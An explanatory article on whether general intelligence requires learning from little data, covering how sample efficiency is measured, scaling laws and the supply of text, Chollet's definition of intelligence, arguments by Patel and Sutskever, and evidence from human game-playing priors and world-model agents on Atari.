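# Does general intelligence require learning from little data? Sample efficiency in people and large AI models

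## What sample efficiency is and how it is measured

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The learner can be a person, an animal or a computer program, and the data can be sentences, photographs, games of chess or attempts to pick up a cup. Someone who passes a driving test after 20 hours of practice is more sample-efficient at driving than someone who needs 60. Some researchers call it "data efficiency".

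Sample efficiency matters in artificial intelligence because developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on trillions of tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word. People become competent with orders of magnitude less data, and Albert Gu, in *More learning, less data*, takes this as evidence that a more efficient way of learning exists. Many researchers draw a stronger conclusion, the requirement claim, which holds that a general intelligence, one that could take on roughly any task a person can, must be able to learn from little data. They reason that some tasks provide little data, as with a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen or a biologist with forty patients. Others reply that the comparison with people is unfair, or that developers can buy or make whatever data is missing. Resolving these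 disagreements requires measuring sample efficiency, which is harder than defining it.

### Reading a factor off two learning curves

Suppose two programs learn to name the species of bird in a photograph. At intervals someone tests them on pictures they have not seen. Each program's scores, set against the number of labelled photographs it has had, form its learning curve. With invented numbers:

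| Labelled photographs | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 60% |
| 200 | 60% | 80% |
| 400 | 70% | 90% |
| 800 | 80% | 93% |
| 1,600 | 90% | 95% |

The data-efficiency factor is how many times more data a baseline method would need to match a better one. If learner A reaches a target score of 80% after 800 photographs and learner B reaches it after 200, B has a factor of 4 relative to A. The factor depends on the target score, and for these learners it is only 2 at 60%. Comparing scores at the same amount of data measures something different. B leads by 20 points at 200 photographs, but that lead alone is not enough to work out how many photographs B saves.

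Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured language models in this way. They used validation loss, a model's prediction error on text held out from training, where lower is better. They trained models by a standard recipe on 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 million tokens and fitted a curve through the four results. Then they estimated the loss that their own best recipe, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, could reach on 200 million tokens. On the fitted curve, the standard recipe needs a little over a billion tokens to reach that loss, or 5.17 times as many. This factor is partly an extrapolation, since it assumes an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The best combination they actually trained had five models, each with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its factor was 3.75.

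A weak baseline inflates the measured gain in sample efficiency. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues further trained an existing Meta model on mathematical text. Their method, using 4 billion tokens, beat ordinary training on 73 billion, for a reported factor of 17.5. But the ordinary run kept the settings of an earlier study. On the 4 billion tokens, updating the model on smaller batches of text alone raised its average on three mathematics tests from 30.6% to 34.5%, before any repetition or averaging of models. Some of the 17.5 therefore comes from correcting poor settings.

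One way to avoid choosing a target is to average over the whole curve. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, rescale accuracy so that 0 is the model's score before it is given any examples of the task and 1 is roughly human level, then average the curve between 0 and 5,000 examples. A task that the model learns to do well almost at once scores near 1. This score is convenient for ranking tasks, but it doesn't directly give a number of examples.

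Each of these measures needs a rule for counting data. Our World in Data (2026) counts each distinct example once, however often the learner goes back to it. A hundred bird photographs viewed ten times still count as a hundred examples, although each viewing uses more electricity.

### Data and computation

Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. A method can use less data but more computation, as the five averaged models did. Each learned from the same 200 million tokens, so training all five took five times as much computation as training one.

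*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that whether it is more useful to save data or computation depends on which is scarce. A developer with plenty of text and limited computation does best to enlarge the model and the dataset together. Once the developer has used all the text, extra computation only allows more passes over it. Each full pass is called an epoch. The paper cites experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) in which training for up to four epochs helped nearly as much as training on new text, after which the gains diminished.

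The yearly gains in "algorithmic efficiency" that people quote in debates about AI progress are savings in computation, not in training data. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, defined these gains as the reduction over time in the computation needed to reach a past capability. They found that training a model to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times fewer operations by 2019.

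A more recent and much-quoted estimate is a sixfold gain per year. It comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models on a single scale of capability with the help of 38 benchmarks and then fitted a simple relation:

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability and F is the number of operations used to train it. The constant k is how much capability rises when computation is multiplied by a given factor, and b accounts for everything else. Based on three generations of Meta's Llama models, k is estimated at 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The uncertainty is large, with the factor ranging from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50, depending on which Llama generation is used to estimate k.

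The equation does not include the amount of data. If a developer reached the same capability with the same computation and half the text, sample efficiency would double, but C, F and b would stay the same. Better-chosen text, however, would raise b even if the model needed as much text as before.

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) think that some of the efficiency gains in language models come from better use of data, but they add that nobody knows the share. The savings in computation also vary with the size of the model. Earlier work had put the improvement between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations on small training runs and surveyed the literature for the rest, but could account for less than a factor of 100. Their evidence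 suggests that most of the remaining improvement comes from methods whose benefit grows with the amount of computation.

### Four places where a model can learn

A language model learns in stages, and each has its own appetite for data.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes pretraining as the source of a model's latent abilities and the later stages as ways of drawing them out.

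Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, and the amount of data it needs varies widely between tasks. Je and Raffel fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 30 specialised tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. Accuracy rose sharply with the first 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it barely changed at first and rose steeply only once the training set was much larger. The model's score before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of which pattern a task would follow.

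In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A model can gain a lot of skill this way without any improvement in pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December 2026. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on a composite index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had losses of about 0.904 and 0.902, and scored 127 and 149. The data in reinforcement learning consists largely of the model's own attempts, and there is no agreed way to convert those attempts into an equivalent amount of text written by others.

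In-context learning is learning a task from material in the prompt, such as three worked examples or the manual for an unfamiliar machine, without changing the model's parameters. The model retains what it learned only while that material remains in its context. GPT-3, released in 2020, was OpenAI's first model to do this well from a few examples.

A large model may need a great many documents to learn a fact in pretraining but only one sentence to use it in context. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models search their own pretraining text while answering questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this helped about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining computation. The models had failed to absorb much of the useful information in that text during pretraining, but they could use it immediately when the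 right passage was in the prompt. Whether large models are sample-efficient therefore depends on whether we measure learning in pretraining or in context.

### What the learner already knew

A prior is what a learner assumes or knows before it sees the data for a task. A lifelong birdwatcher may learn to recognise a new warbler from one photograph, because they know from years in the field which differences matter (the bar on the wing, the stripe over the eye) and which are only effects of the light. A program that starts from random parameters has to learn all of this from the photographs.

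Pretraining gives a language model a prior of this sort. Je and Raffel note that fine-tuning a pretrained model can take orders of magnitude less task-specific data than training one on the same task from scratch. The model that learned some of their tasks from 50 examples belongs to Meta's Llama 3 series, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. How sample-efficient the model is therefore depends on whether its pretraining data is counted along with the 50 examples.

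Samples can legitimately be counted from the start of a task or from the start of the learner's history. A hospital that wants to know how many scans its doctors must label should count from the start of the task. A researcher comparing how brains and computers learn has to count from the start of the learner's history, and decide how to account for what a child is born with. A figure for sample efficiency means little unless its author says where the count began, and much of the disagreement over people and machines comes from comparing a person's count for one task with a model's count for its whole history.

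### Scaling laws and the supply of text

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues established this pattern for language models in 2020. Each doubling of the data removes about the same fraction of the error that more data could still remove, provided the model is large enough to benefit. Each further step therefore takes twice as much text as the one before. Some error always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI says it does not know how much.

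A more sample-efficient method has a lower curve. Kim and colleagues found that the curves for their recipes fell at nearly the same rate. If that pattern held, the data-efficiency factor would stay roughly constant as datasets grow, but their largest dataset was almost ten thousand times smaller than Llama 3's.

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) summarises the best-known refinement, the 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla. According to that work, a developer should increase the model's size and the amount of data together to get the most from a given amount of computation. The data then grows roughly as the square root of the computation, so four times as much computation requires twice as much text.

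According to figures that Kim and colleagues cite, the amount of text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. After five years at those rates, there would be roughly 1,000 times as much computation but only 16% more text.

Both figures are rough. For text, Villalobos and colleagues settled on a range of 0 to 10% a year after finding that the indirect evidence conflicted. For instance, Google's index had hardly grown in a decade, although people kept adding pages. Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research institute Epoch AI, put growth at about 7% in April 2024, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast*. For computation, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now estimates that the amount used to train leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a likely range of 4 to 6.

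Computation has not risen smoothly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than the model before it. Outside estimates may also be too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the computation behind its models, and that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations each. Computation would still outgrow text by a factor of about 20 in five years, even if it only doubled each year and text grew by 10% a year.

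Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, describe the field as entering a period in which computation outgrows good text, and find that substituting one for the other brings diminishing returns. How soon text runs short depends on how much there is. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. After adjusting for poor-quality pages and for repeated passes over the good ones, they put the effective stock at around 300 trillion, and no later count of similar scope seems to have replaced theirs. That is twenty times what Meta used for Llama 3. The datasets behind notable models had been growing 2.4 times a year, and at that rate they would grow twentyfold in under three and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues projected that developers would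 use up the stock some time between 2026 and 2032.

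## The case that general intelligence requires learning from little data

Some fields have never had much data. Paul Eremenko runs P-1 AI, a company that wants to automate the engineering of physical products. In Sequoia Capital's *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*, he estimates that perhaps a thousand aircraft have been designed since the birth of aviation, far too few to train a large model. Psychotherapists see patients every day, but hardly any record the sessions, because patients expect privacy. People who think general intelligence requires learning from little data worry more about fields like these than about when developers will run out of web pages.

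Different people defend different parts of the argument. Put together, it has four premises:

1. A general intelligence must be able to work in fields where data is scarce.
2. Text is exceptional, because it is plentiful and also dense with things that people have already worked out.
3. What a model learns from text does not carry over far enough to make up for the data that other fields lack.
4. Nobody can collect or simulate the missing data in the amounts that present methods need.

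If these premises are true, a system that learns as inefficiently as present models cannot be a general intelligence. The conclusion would follow without the premise about text, which is included to counter the inference that developers can produce a good cook or a good biologist by gathering enough data, as they did with fluent language. The other premises are all necessary. The scarcity of data would not matter if skill carried over well from text, or if a simulator could supply convincing data for any field.

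### Defining intelligence as efficient learning

The same conclusion follows more directly, without premises about the supply of data, if intelligence is defined as efficiency in acquiring skills. François Chollet proposed this definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), when he was a researcher at Google.

Chollet first argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. But a chess program's skill may come from rules its programmers wrote or from an enormous number of practice games. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill either way. He imagines a program that stores every situation from its practice data in a table, with an action for each. In a new situation, it uses the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, such a program could master any video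 game, but it would be no better at handling anything unlike its stored cases.

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, saw this kind of reasoning as moving the goalposts. She wrote that each time somebody got a program to do something clever, critics replied that this was not thinking. Chollet answers that the critics were right. He argues that the intelligence belonged to the researchers who worked out how to build a chess program, and that the program is only what they produced.

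His definition scores a system on a range of tasks, which he calls its scope. Leaving out some averaging over possible courses of training, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over the scope. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and skill is the level that the system has to reach.

Chollet counts a learner's priors only so far as they are useful for the task, and defines experience as the useful information the learner receives in training. He measures both against the shortest computer program that could do the task well enough. If the learner's starting state would let you write that program with 30% less code, the learner's priors for the task are 0.3.

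Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from the practice. Chollet gives the example of points on a line, each labelled true or false. The learner sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, and the simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. The test includes −0.1, which is also true. The simple rule fails, but a learner that kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. When the simplest rule from practice also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

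Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task, with the same value and generalisation difficulty. One starts with priors of 0.1 and needs 0.3 of experience, while the other starts with 0.2 and needs 0.6. The totals are 0.4 and 0.8, so the first system scores twice as high on this task.

Chollet counts as experience only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner, so a page about medieval taxes adds nothing to a model's experience of naming birds. If a fast learner has absorbed everything useful after ten steps of a hundred-step course, he counts only those ten steps, but he counts all hundred for a slow learner. A model's trillions of pretraining tokens therefore can't go directly into his formula.

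The formula also makes it less important whether pretraining counts as experience or as part of what a model brings to a task. Treating it as the latter moves most of that information from experience to priors, but the formula adds the two together. Chollet leaves out only people's inborn learning strategies, such as assumptions about cause and effect, because he regards them as intelligence itself.

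No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate these scores exactly. Chollet recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. His test, ARC, consists of coloured-grid puzzles, each with about three worked examples. The puzzles rely on notions he thinks people are born with, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

Chollet's definition shows that general intelligence requires learning from little data only if one accepts the definition, and he does not insist that people should. He writes that many definitions may be valid, and that skill is a perfectly good measure when doing the task is the end goal. He also treats generality as a spectrum, so his definition sets no minimum efficiency for a system to count as general. He uses humans as the reference point because human tasks are the ones we know how to assess, and he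 sees no reason why machines could not surpass humans.

Others have questioned how much of intelligence Chollet's definition captures. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by "intelligence", but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), warns that a definition based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's may be so narrow, when ARC is used as the test for it, that it measures only aptitude at a certain kind of puzzle. A system could then know more than an educated adult and still fall far short of AGI under that definition.

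Different kinds of efficiency can also be confused. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC, compares the cost and performance of different systems and finds that some with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold. It presents this as support for Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. But his formula concerns information, and he lists computation separately as a possible addition.

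### Learning one skill after another

The longer argument that general intelligence requires learning from little data starts from the work a general intelligence would have to do. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made a version of this argument in June 2026 in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He relies most on the premise that learning does not carry over far enough from one task to others.

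Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. In his view, models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and used computation to produce it. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes finds one, so developers first pay experts to demonstrate each kind of task. Patel cites job advertisements in which Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply such data, seek lawyers to write realistic merger documents and Word specialists to polish old files. He thinks every skill requires at least hundreds of experts. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

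These costs matter to Patel's argument because they come after pretraining. He says that a pretrained model, unlike an educated person, needs 100 different professors to learn another programming language. The example counts against the defense that pretraining only makes up for what people inherit from evolution. If that were all pretraining did, a pretrained model would need little data to learn further skills.

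However, Patel estimated the number of experts himself, and companies may buy more than a model needs. A company that wants nearly every contract to be right may hire hundreds of lawyers to gain the last few percentage points of accuracy. Some of the specialised tasks that Je and Raffel tested took only 50 examples. Patel also cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He reasons that competitors can easily copy data out of a public model but not private training methods, so catching up this quickly suggests that data drives progress. Competitors would also catch up quickly if methods spread through published research and engineers who change jobs.

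A common reply is that larger models learn more from the same text, so the problem may go away as models grow. Patel used the Chinchilla scaling law to calculate a limit on this gain. In that law, a model's error is the sum of a fixed part, a part that shrinks as the model grows and a part that shrinks as the data grows. When a developer has balanced model size and data for the available computation, the last two parts are similar in magnitude. An infinitely large model would eliminate the part due to model size, so the part due to data could nearly double without raising the total. Because error falls slowly with data, the developer could reach the same error with roughly a tenth as much data. Patel puts the human advantage in data efficiency at between thousands and millions of times, and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve altogether. His calculation covers only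 making a model larger without changing its design or training method.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, also relies on the premise about carry-over. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Patel from November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme.

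The analogy treats learning slowly and generalising poorly as one fault, but they can occur separately. A student who does well after 100 hours is sample-efficient at competitive programming. The premise about carry-over depends instead on generalisation, which is how much that learning helps with other work. A model could in principle learn each new task slowly but apply what it learned widely, and it would then need to learn fewer tasks.

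Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain some of the human advantage. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may inherit a great deal that helps with driving or picking up a cup. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He infers that people have a better method of learning, and Gu argues similarly. Even if such a method exists, that does not by itself show that a general intelligence would need it.

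Sutskever thinks the term AGI arose as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs, and encouraged people to imagine a finished system that could already do everything. By that standard, people are not AGIs, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and have to keep learning. He would rather build something like a brilliant 15-year-old who could go on to become a programmer or a doctor. His position is close to Chollet's, although he reached it by thinking about jobs.

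In the same interview, however, Patel raised the possibility that copies of one model could do many jobs at once and combine what they learned, which people cannot do. If 10,000 copies worked as accountants for a year, they would have 10,000 years of accounting experience between them, so the model would not need to learn quickly. Pooling would help much less with a job that only a few copies ever do.

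Some sceptics, who think that general intelligence is a long way off, also argue that having a skill means keeping it when circumstances change, and that just after a change the old data is out of date and there is hardly any new data. Chollet's paper gives the example of OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. Five learned only one game, so it is weak evidence about language models, which can read about a change in the prompt. But the sceptics have identified a shortage that money cannot prevent, because nobody can buy records of events that have not happened yet.

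### Whether anyone can supply the missing data

Text was unusually convenient training data because developers could use all of it without thinking hard about what to include. Sutskever describes pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". For reinforcement learning, developers have to decide what to teach and then build exercises for it. According to The Decoder, researchers at Meta and New York University call text a lossy compression of reality and study models that also learn from images and video. They therefore agree that language is a special case, but they are looking for other data to add.

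Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that has raised $180 million, bases its argument mainly on the scarcity of data. Its founders told TechCrunch that robotics and scientific discovery are important fields with very little data. They said a model a million times more data-efficient would probably be a million times easier to put into the economy. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. To close that gap, it is considering new loss functions, which measure the error that training is meant to reduce. It may also replace gradient descent, the procedure used to adjust the parameters of nearly all current models.

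An estimate like this shows how much models might improve, but not how much they must improve to reach general intelligence. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Core Automation to build models that need 100 times less data and learn continuously from experience. The Decoder reports that he considers continuous learning essential for general intelligence. If he reached his data target, people would still be at least 1,000 times more efficient than his models, by Flapping Airplanes' estimate.

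The backers of this research sometimes overstate the shortage of data. Sequoia Capital, which invested in Flapping Airplanes, says there is only one internet and "we've run out of it". Villalobos and colleagues are less definite, projecting that the data could last until as late as 2032. In any case, the claim that general intelligence requires learning from little data would depend on fields that the internet hardly covers.

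Gu makes the weaker claim that progress in data efficiency is an indicator of wider progress in AI, rather than a condition of general intelligence. He notes that most of the work of building a large model now goes into selecting and preparing its data, and he suspects this is because models learn inefficiently. A model that was better at forming abstractions and ignoring noise would need less of this work. He also expects more efficient models to be useful in fields that lack data or money.

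The company Q Labs has turned the problem into a contest called the Slowrun. According to *q0* (2026), entrants train a language model on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on computation or time, and the lowest validation loss wins. The aim is to find methods that would be too slow to win a race against the clock. Supporters of the contest argue that robotics and biology companies have every reason to spend 1,000 times more on computation if it would bring much better results, and that they haven't done so because nobody knows how to turn the computation into suitable data. This is fair evidence about the present but weaker evidence about the future, because a good simulator would quickly change the situation.

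The question is still open in robotics. World Labs, in *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026), accepts that each new task or environment can take a lot of manual effort, and that failures on real machines are slow to find and costly to recover from. But unlike Flapping Airplanes, it concludes that better learning algorithms will not be enough, and it proposes to create the experience in simulation. The roboticist Sergey Levine told Patel that once robots are good enough to be useful, they will collect experience as they work and improve from it. He thinks this could begin very soon, especially for robots with a narrow range of duties.

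Levine's expectation depends on robots becoming useful before they have much data. That is easier when the task is folding laundry, which millions of households need, than when it is a repair that comes up once a year. The premise that data will be missing therefore seems much more plausible for rare tasks than for common ones, and anyone who claims that general intelligence requires learning from little data has to show that it must handle the rare tasks too.

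### What efficient learning might be required for

People who say that general intelligence "requires" sample efficiency may mean that a system needs it to count as generally intelligent, to reach general ability at all, or to be useful. These claims need different support.

| Efficient learning is necessary for a system to | What the argument needs |
|---|---|
| deserve the name | a definition such as Chollet's, and a minimum level of efficiency |
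| reach general ability | tasks with scarce data that the system must be able to do, too little carry-over from text, no way to supply the missing data, and no less efficient system that can invent a better method |
| be useful | scarce data, poor carry-over and no substitute data in the particular field where someone wants to use it |

The claim about the name doesn't depend on any of the four premises. No experiment could refute it, and it implies nothing about what a system will be able to do. If an inefficient model could do every job in the economy, Chollet could consistently call it highly skilled but not very intelligent, and its users might not care about the distinction. Sutskever's preference for a system that can learn any job is also partly a choice of words, but it matters in practice because new jobs appear and old ones change.

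Whether a system needs efficient learning to reach general ability depends partly on how many tasks it must learn. Today's economy has a finite number of jobs, and a developer with enough money could collect data for one after another. This approach would fail only if new tasks appeared faster than anyone could collect data for them, or if the tasks included work such as aircraft design, where records are few and nobody can quickly make more. The sceptics use their argument about change to try to show that new tasks will never stop appearing.

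Patel describes the leading laboratories' plan as automating AI research first and then having the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. If that worked, the eventual general intelligence might learn very efficiently, but the systems that led to it would not have needed to. To rule this out, the argument needs a further premise, that models with poor sample efficiency cannot do the remaining research. Some sceptics accept this premise because they think old data helps less in research than in any other occupation. In the essay, Patel leaves open whether such models can do the research, which is probably the most important question that the four premises miss.

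Learning from little data is not a general requirement for usefulness, as Patel's own essay explains. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training. A model that needs that much data can be, because its developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Much white-collar work consists of common tasks for which companies can collect examples, and Patel takes the laboratories' growing revenue as a sign of how valuable that is.

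He thinks that other jobs, including software engineering, involve problems far from anything in the training data, often daily. He would bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote, largely because AI makes their work more valuable.

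## The case that the comparison with people is unfair

Patel and Sutskever both rely on the observation that people need far less data than models. Many researchers reply that the usual comparisons are between a learner with years of experience and one with none. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent 17 years seeing, moving, riding in cars and guessing what other people will do next, while the neural network in a typical comparison starts from random parameters. The 30 hours therefore resemble fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would be with a pretrained model, which can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt.

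People who make this reply accept that there is a gap, but they think most of it would close if networks started with comparable knowledge and practised in situations they had predicted themselves. They attribute much of the rest to evolution and to the size of the brain, since larger networks need less data. In their view, deep learning (the training of large neural networks) isn't missing anything fundamental.

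### What people bring to a new game

The clearest evidence about prior knowledge comes from an experiment that took some of it away. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They made several altered versions with the same layout and shortest route. For each version, they recruited 120 people online, gave them up to 30 minutes and told them nothing about the goal.

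| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the filled-in space, but no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
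| Plain blocks everywhere, most of them decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first, because nothing on the screen suggested there was a key or a door. In the hardest version, people wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

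To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues tested a curiosity-driven agent, a program that earns extra reward for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. They used a smaller game because the full one was too large for the agent. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces had no significant effect on its performance. But it needed nearly twice as many steps when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

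People evidently rely heavily on what they already know, but this may not explain the whole gap. In the smaller game with ordinary graphics, people needed about 3,000 inputs and the agent needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. People took twenty minutes in the hardest version of the larger game, which is roughly 65,000 inputs at the same rate. The agent still needed about 60 times that many in the smaller, easier game.

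Prior knowledge must also explain some of that remaining factor. The players still knew that things fall, that games have goals and what arrow keys do. When Dubey and colleagues also changed the direction of gravity and scrambled the keys, they had great trouble finishing the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. It is unclear how much of the factor of 60 would remain if a person had no such knowledge.

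Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards and earned almost four times as much.

If prior knowledge matters this much, a model with plenty of it should also do well in a new environment. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of a Google model into Minecraft, a game of digging, building and fighting in a randomly generated world. The copies' only goal was to defeat the dragon at the end, which they did in 27 hours by writing 2,783 short programs to control their players and sharing notes on what went wrong. People typically take 45 hours to finish the main story.

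This was a single run on the easy setting, and the agents died 605 times. They also received exact information about nearby blocks, including ones hidden behind rock, while a person has to look at the screen. The most serious limitation is that the model knew a great deal about Minecraft from pretraining, whereas Dubey's players knew about keys and ladders in general but had never seen the game they were given. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that their run doesn't test whether the model could play an unfamiliar game.

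### Practising inside a world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, including after a given action. It lets a program learn from imagined experience as well as real experience, usually in a repeating cycle:

1. The program acts in the real environment for a while and records what it saw, what it did and what reward it received.
2. Training adjusts the world model until it predicts the next observation and the reward from the current observation and the chosen action.
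3. Starting from a recorded moment, the program chooses an action and the world model predicts the result. The program then chooses its next action from that prediction, and so on.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the choices that led to more predicted reward more likely.
5. The program returns to the real environment, where its new behaviour produces records that correct the world model's mistakes.

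The saving comes from the third and fourth steps, which use no real experience. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that the program needs the real environment only to build and improve the world model. In SimPLe, an early system of this kind for Atari video games, each cycle used 6,400 real frames and 16,000 imagined sequences of play. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that SimPLe achieved a 2.1-fold improvement over a leading method without a world model, for the same amount of real play.

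Imagined practice is useful only while the predictions are accurate. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so a small mistake about where a ball will land can make the later predictions wrong too. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that even 15 imagined steps may be too many.

Their own system looks ahead more selectively. It compresses the screen into a short list of numbers and predicts how each action would change them. Before a move, it samples some candidate actions, follows each a short way ahead and makes more predictions for those that look best. It plays the best action it finds, and training then makes the network more likely to choose well without the search. The system also re-evaluates old games with its current world model, so even early games that it played badly remain useful.

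Wang and colleagues tested EfficientZero V2 on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which a program may take only 100,000 actions per game. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) puts this at 1.85 hours of play, about what a person needs to become reasonably good. The score for each game is

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so 0 means no better than random play and 1 means as good as the human player. EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and it beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games.

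This result best supports the view that the comparison is unfair, because the person had the advantage of a lifetime of experience, while the network started from random parameters. The network still did better in most of the games after two hours, so deep learning doesn't always need more real experience than a person does.

But the results vary widely between games. EfficientZero V2 reached about 14 times the human level in Breakout and 12 times in Demon Attack, and those two games account for about two-fifths of the mean. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 points against the human's 69,571, and in Seaquest it scored 1,974 against 42,055. In Freeway, where a chicken earns a point only by crossing a whole road, it never scored.

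The program seems to do well when rewards are frequent, while people do better when they must guess what might eventually lead to a reward. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) point out in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that the benchmark also leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that programs are "superhuman" at Atari only when compared with a person who has had about two hours of play. No program had averaged even 80% of human world-record scores.

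Work in 2026 has extended these results without removing the weaknesses. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a human-normalised score of 110% with a single model for all 26 games. That is well below EfficientZero V2's average, but researchers usually train a separate model for each game. Feigenbaum and colleagues used no world model and averaged the outputs of five networks. The mean of the middle half of their scores rose from 0.84 to 0.96, but training took about eight times as much computation.

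### Learning Minecraft from recordings

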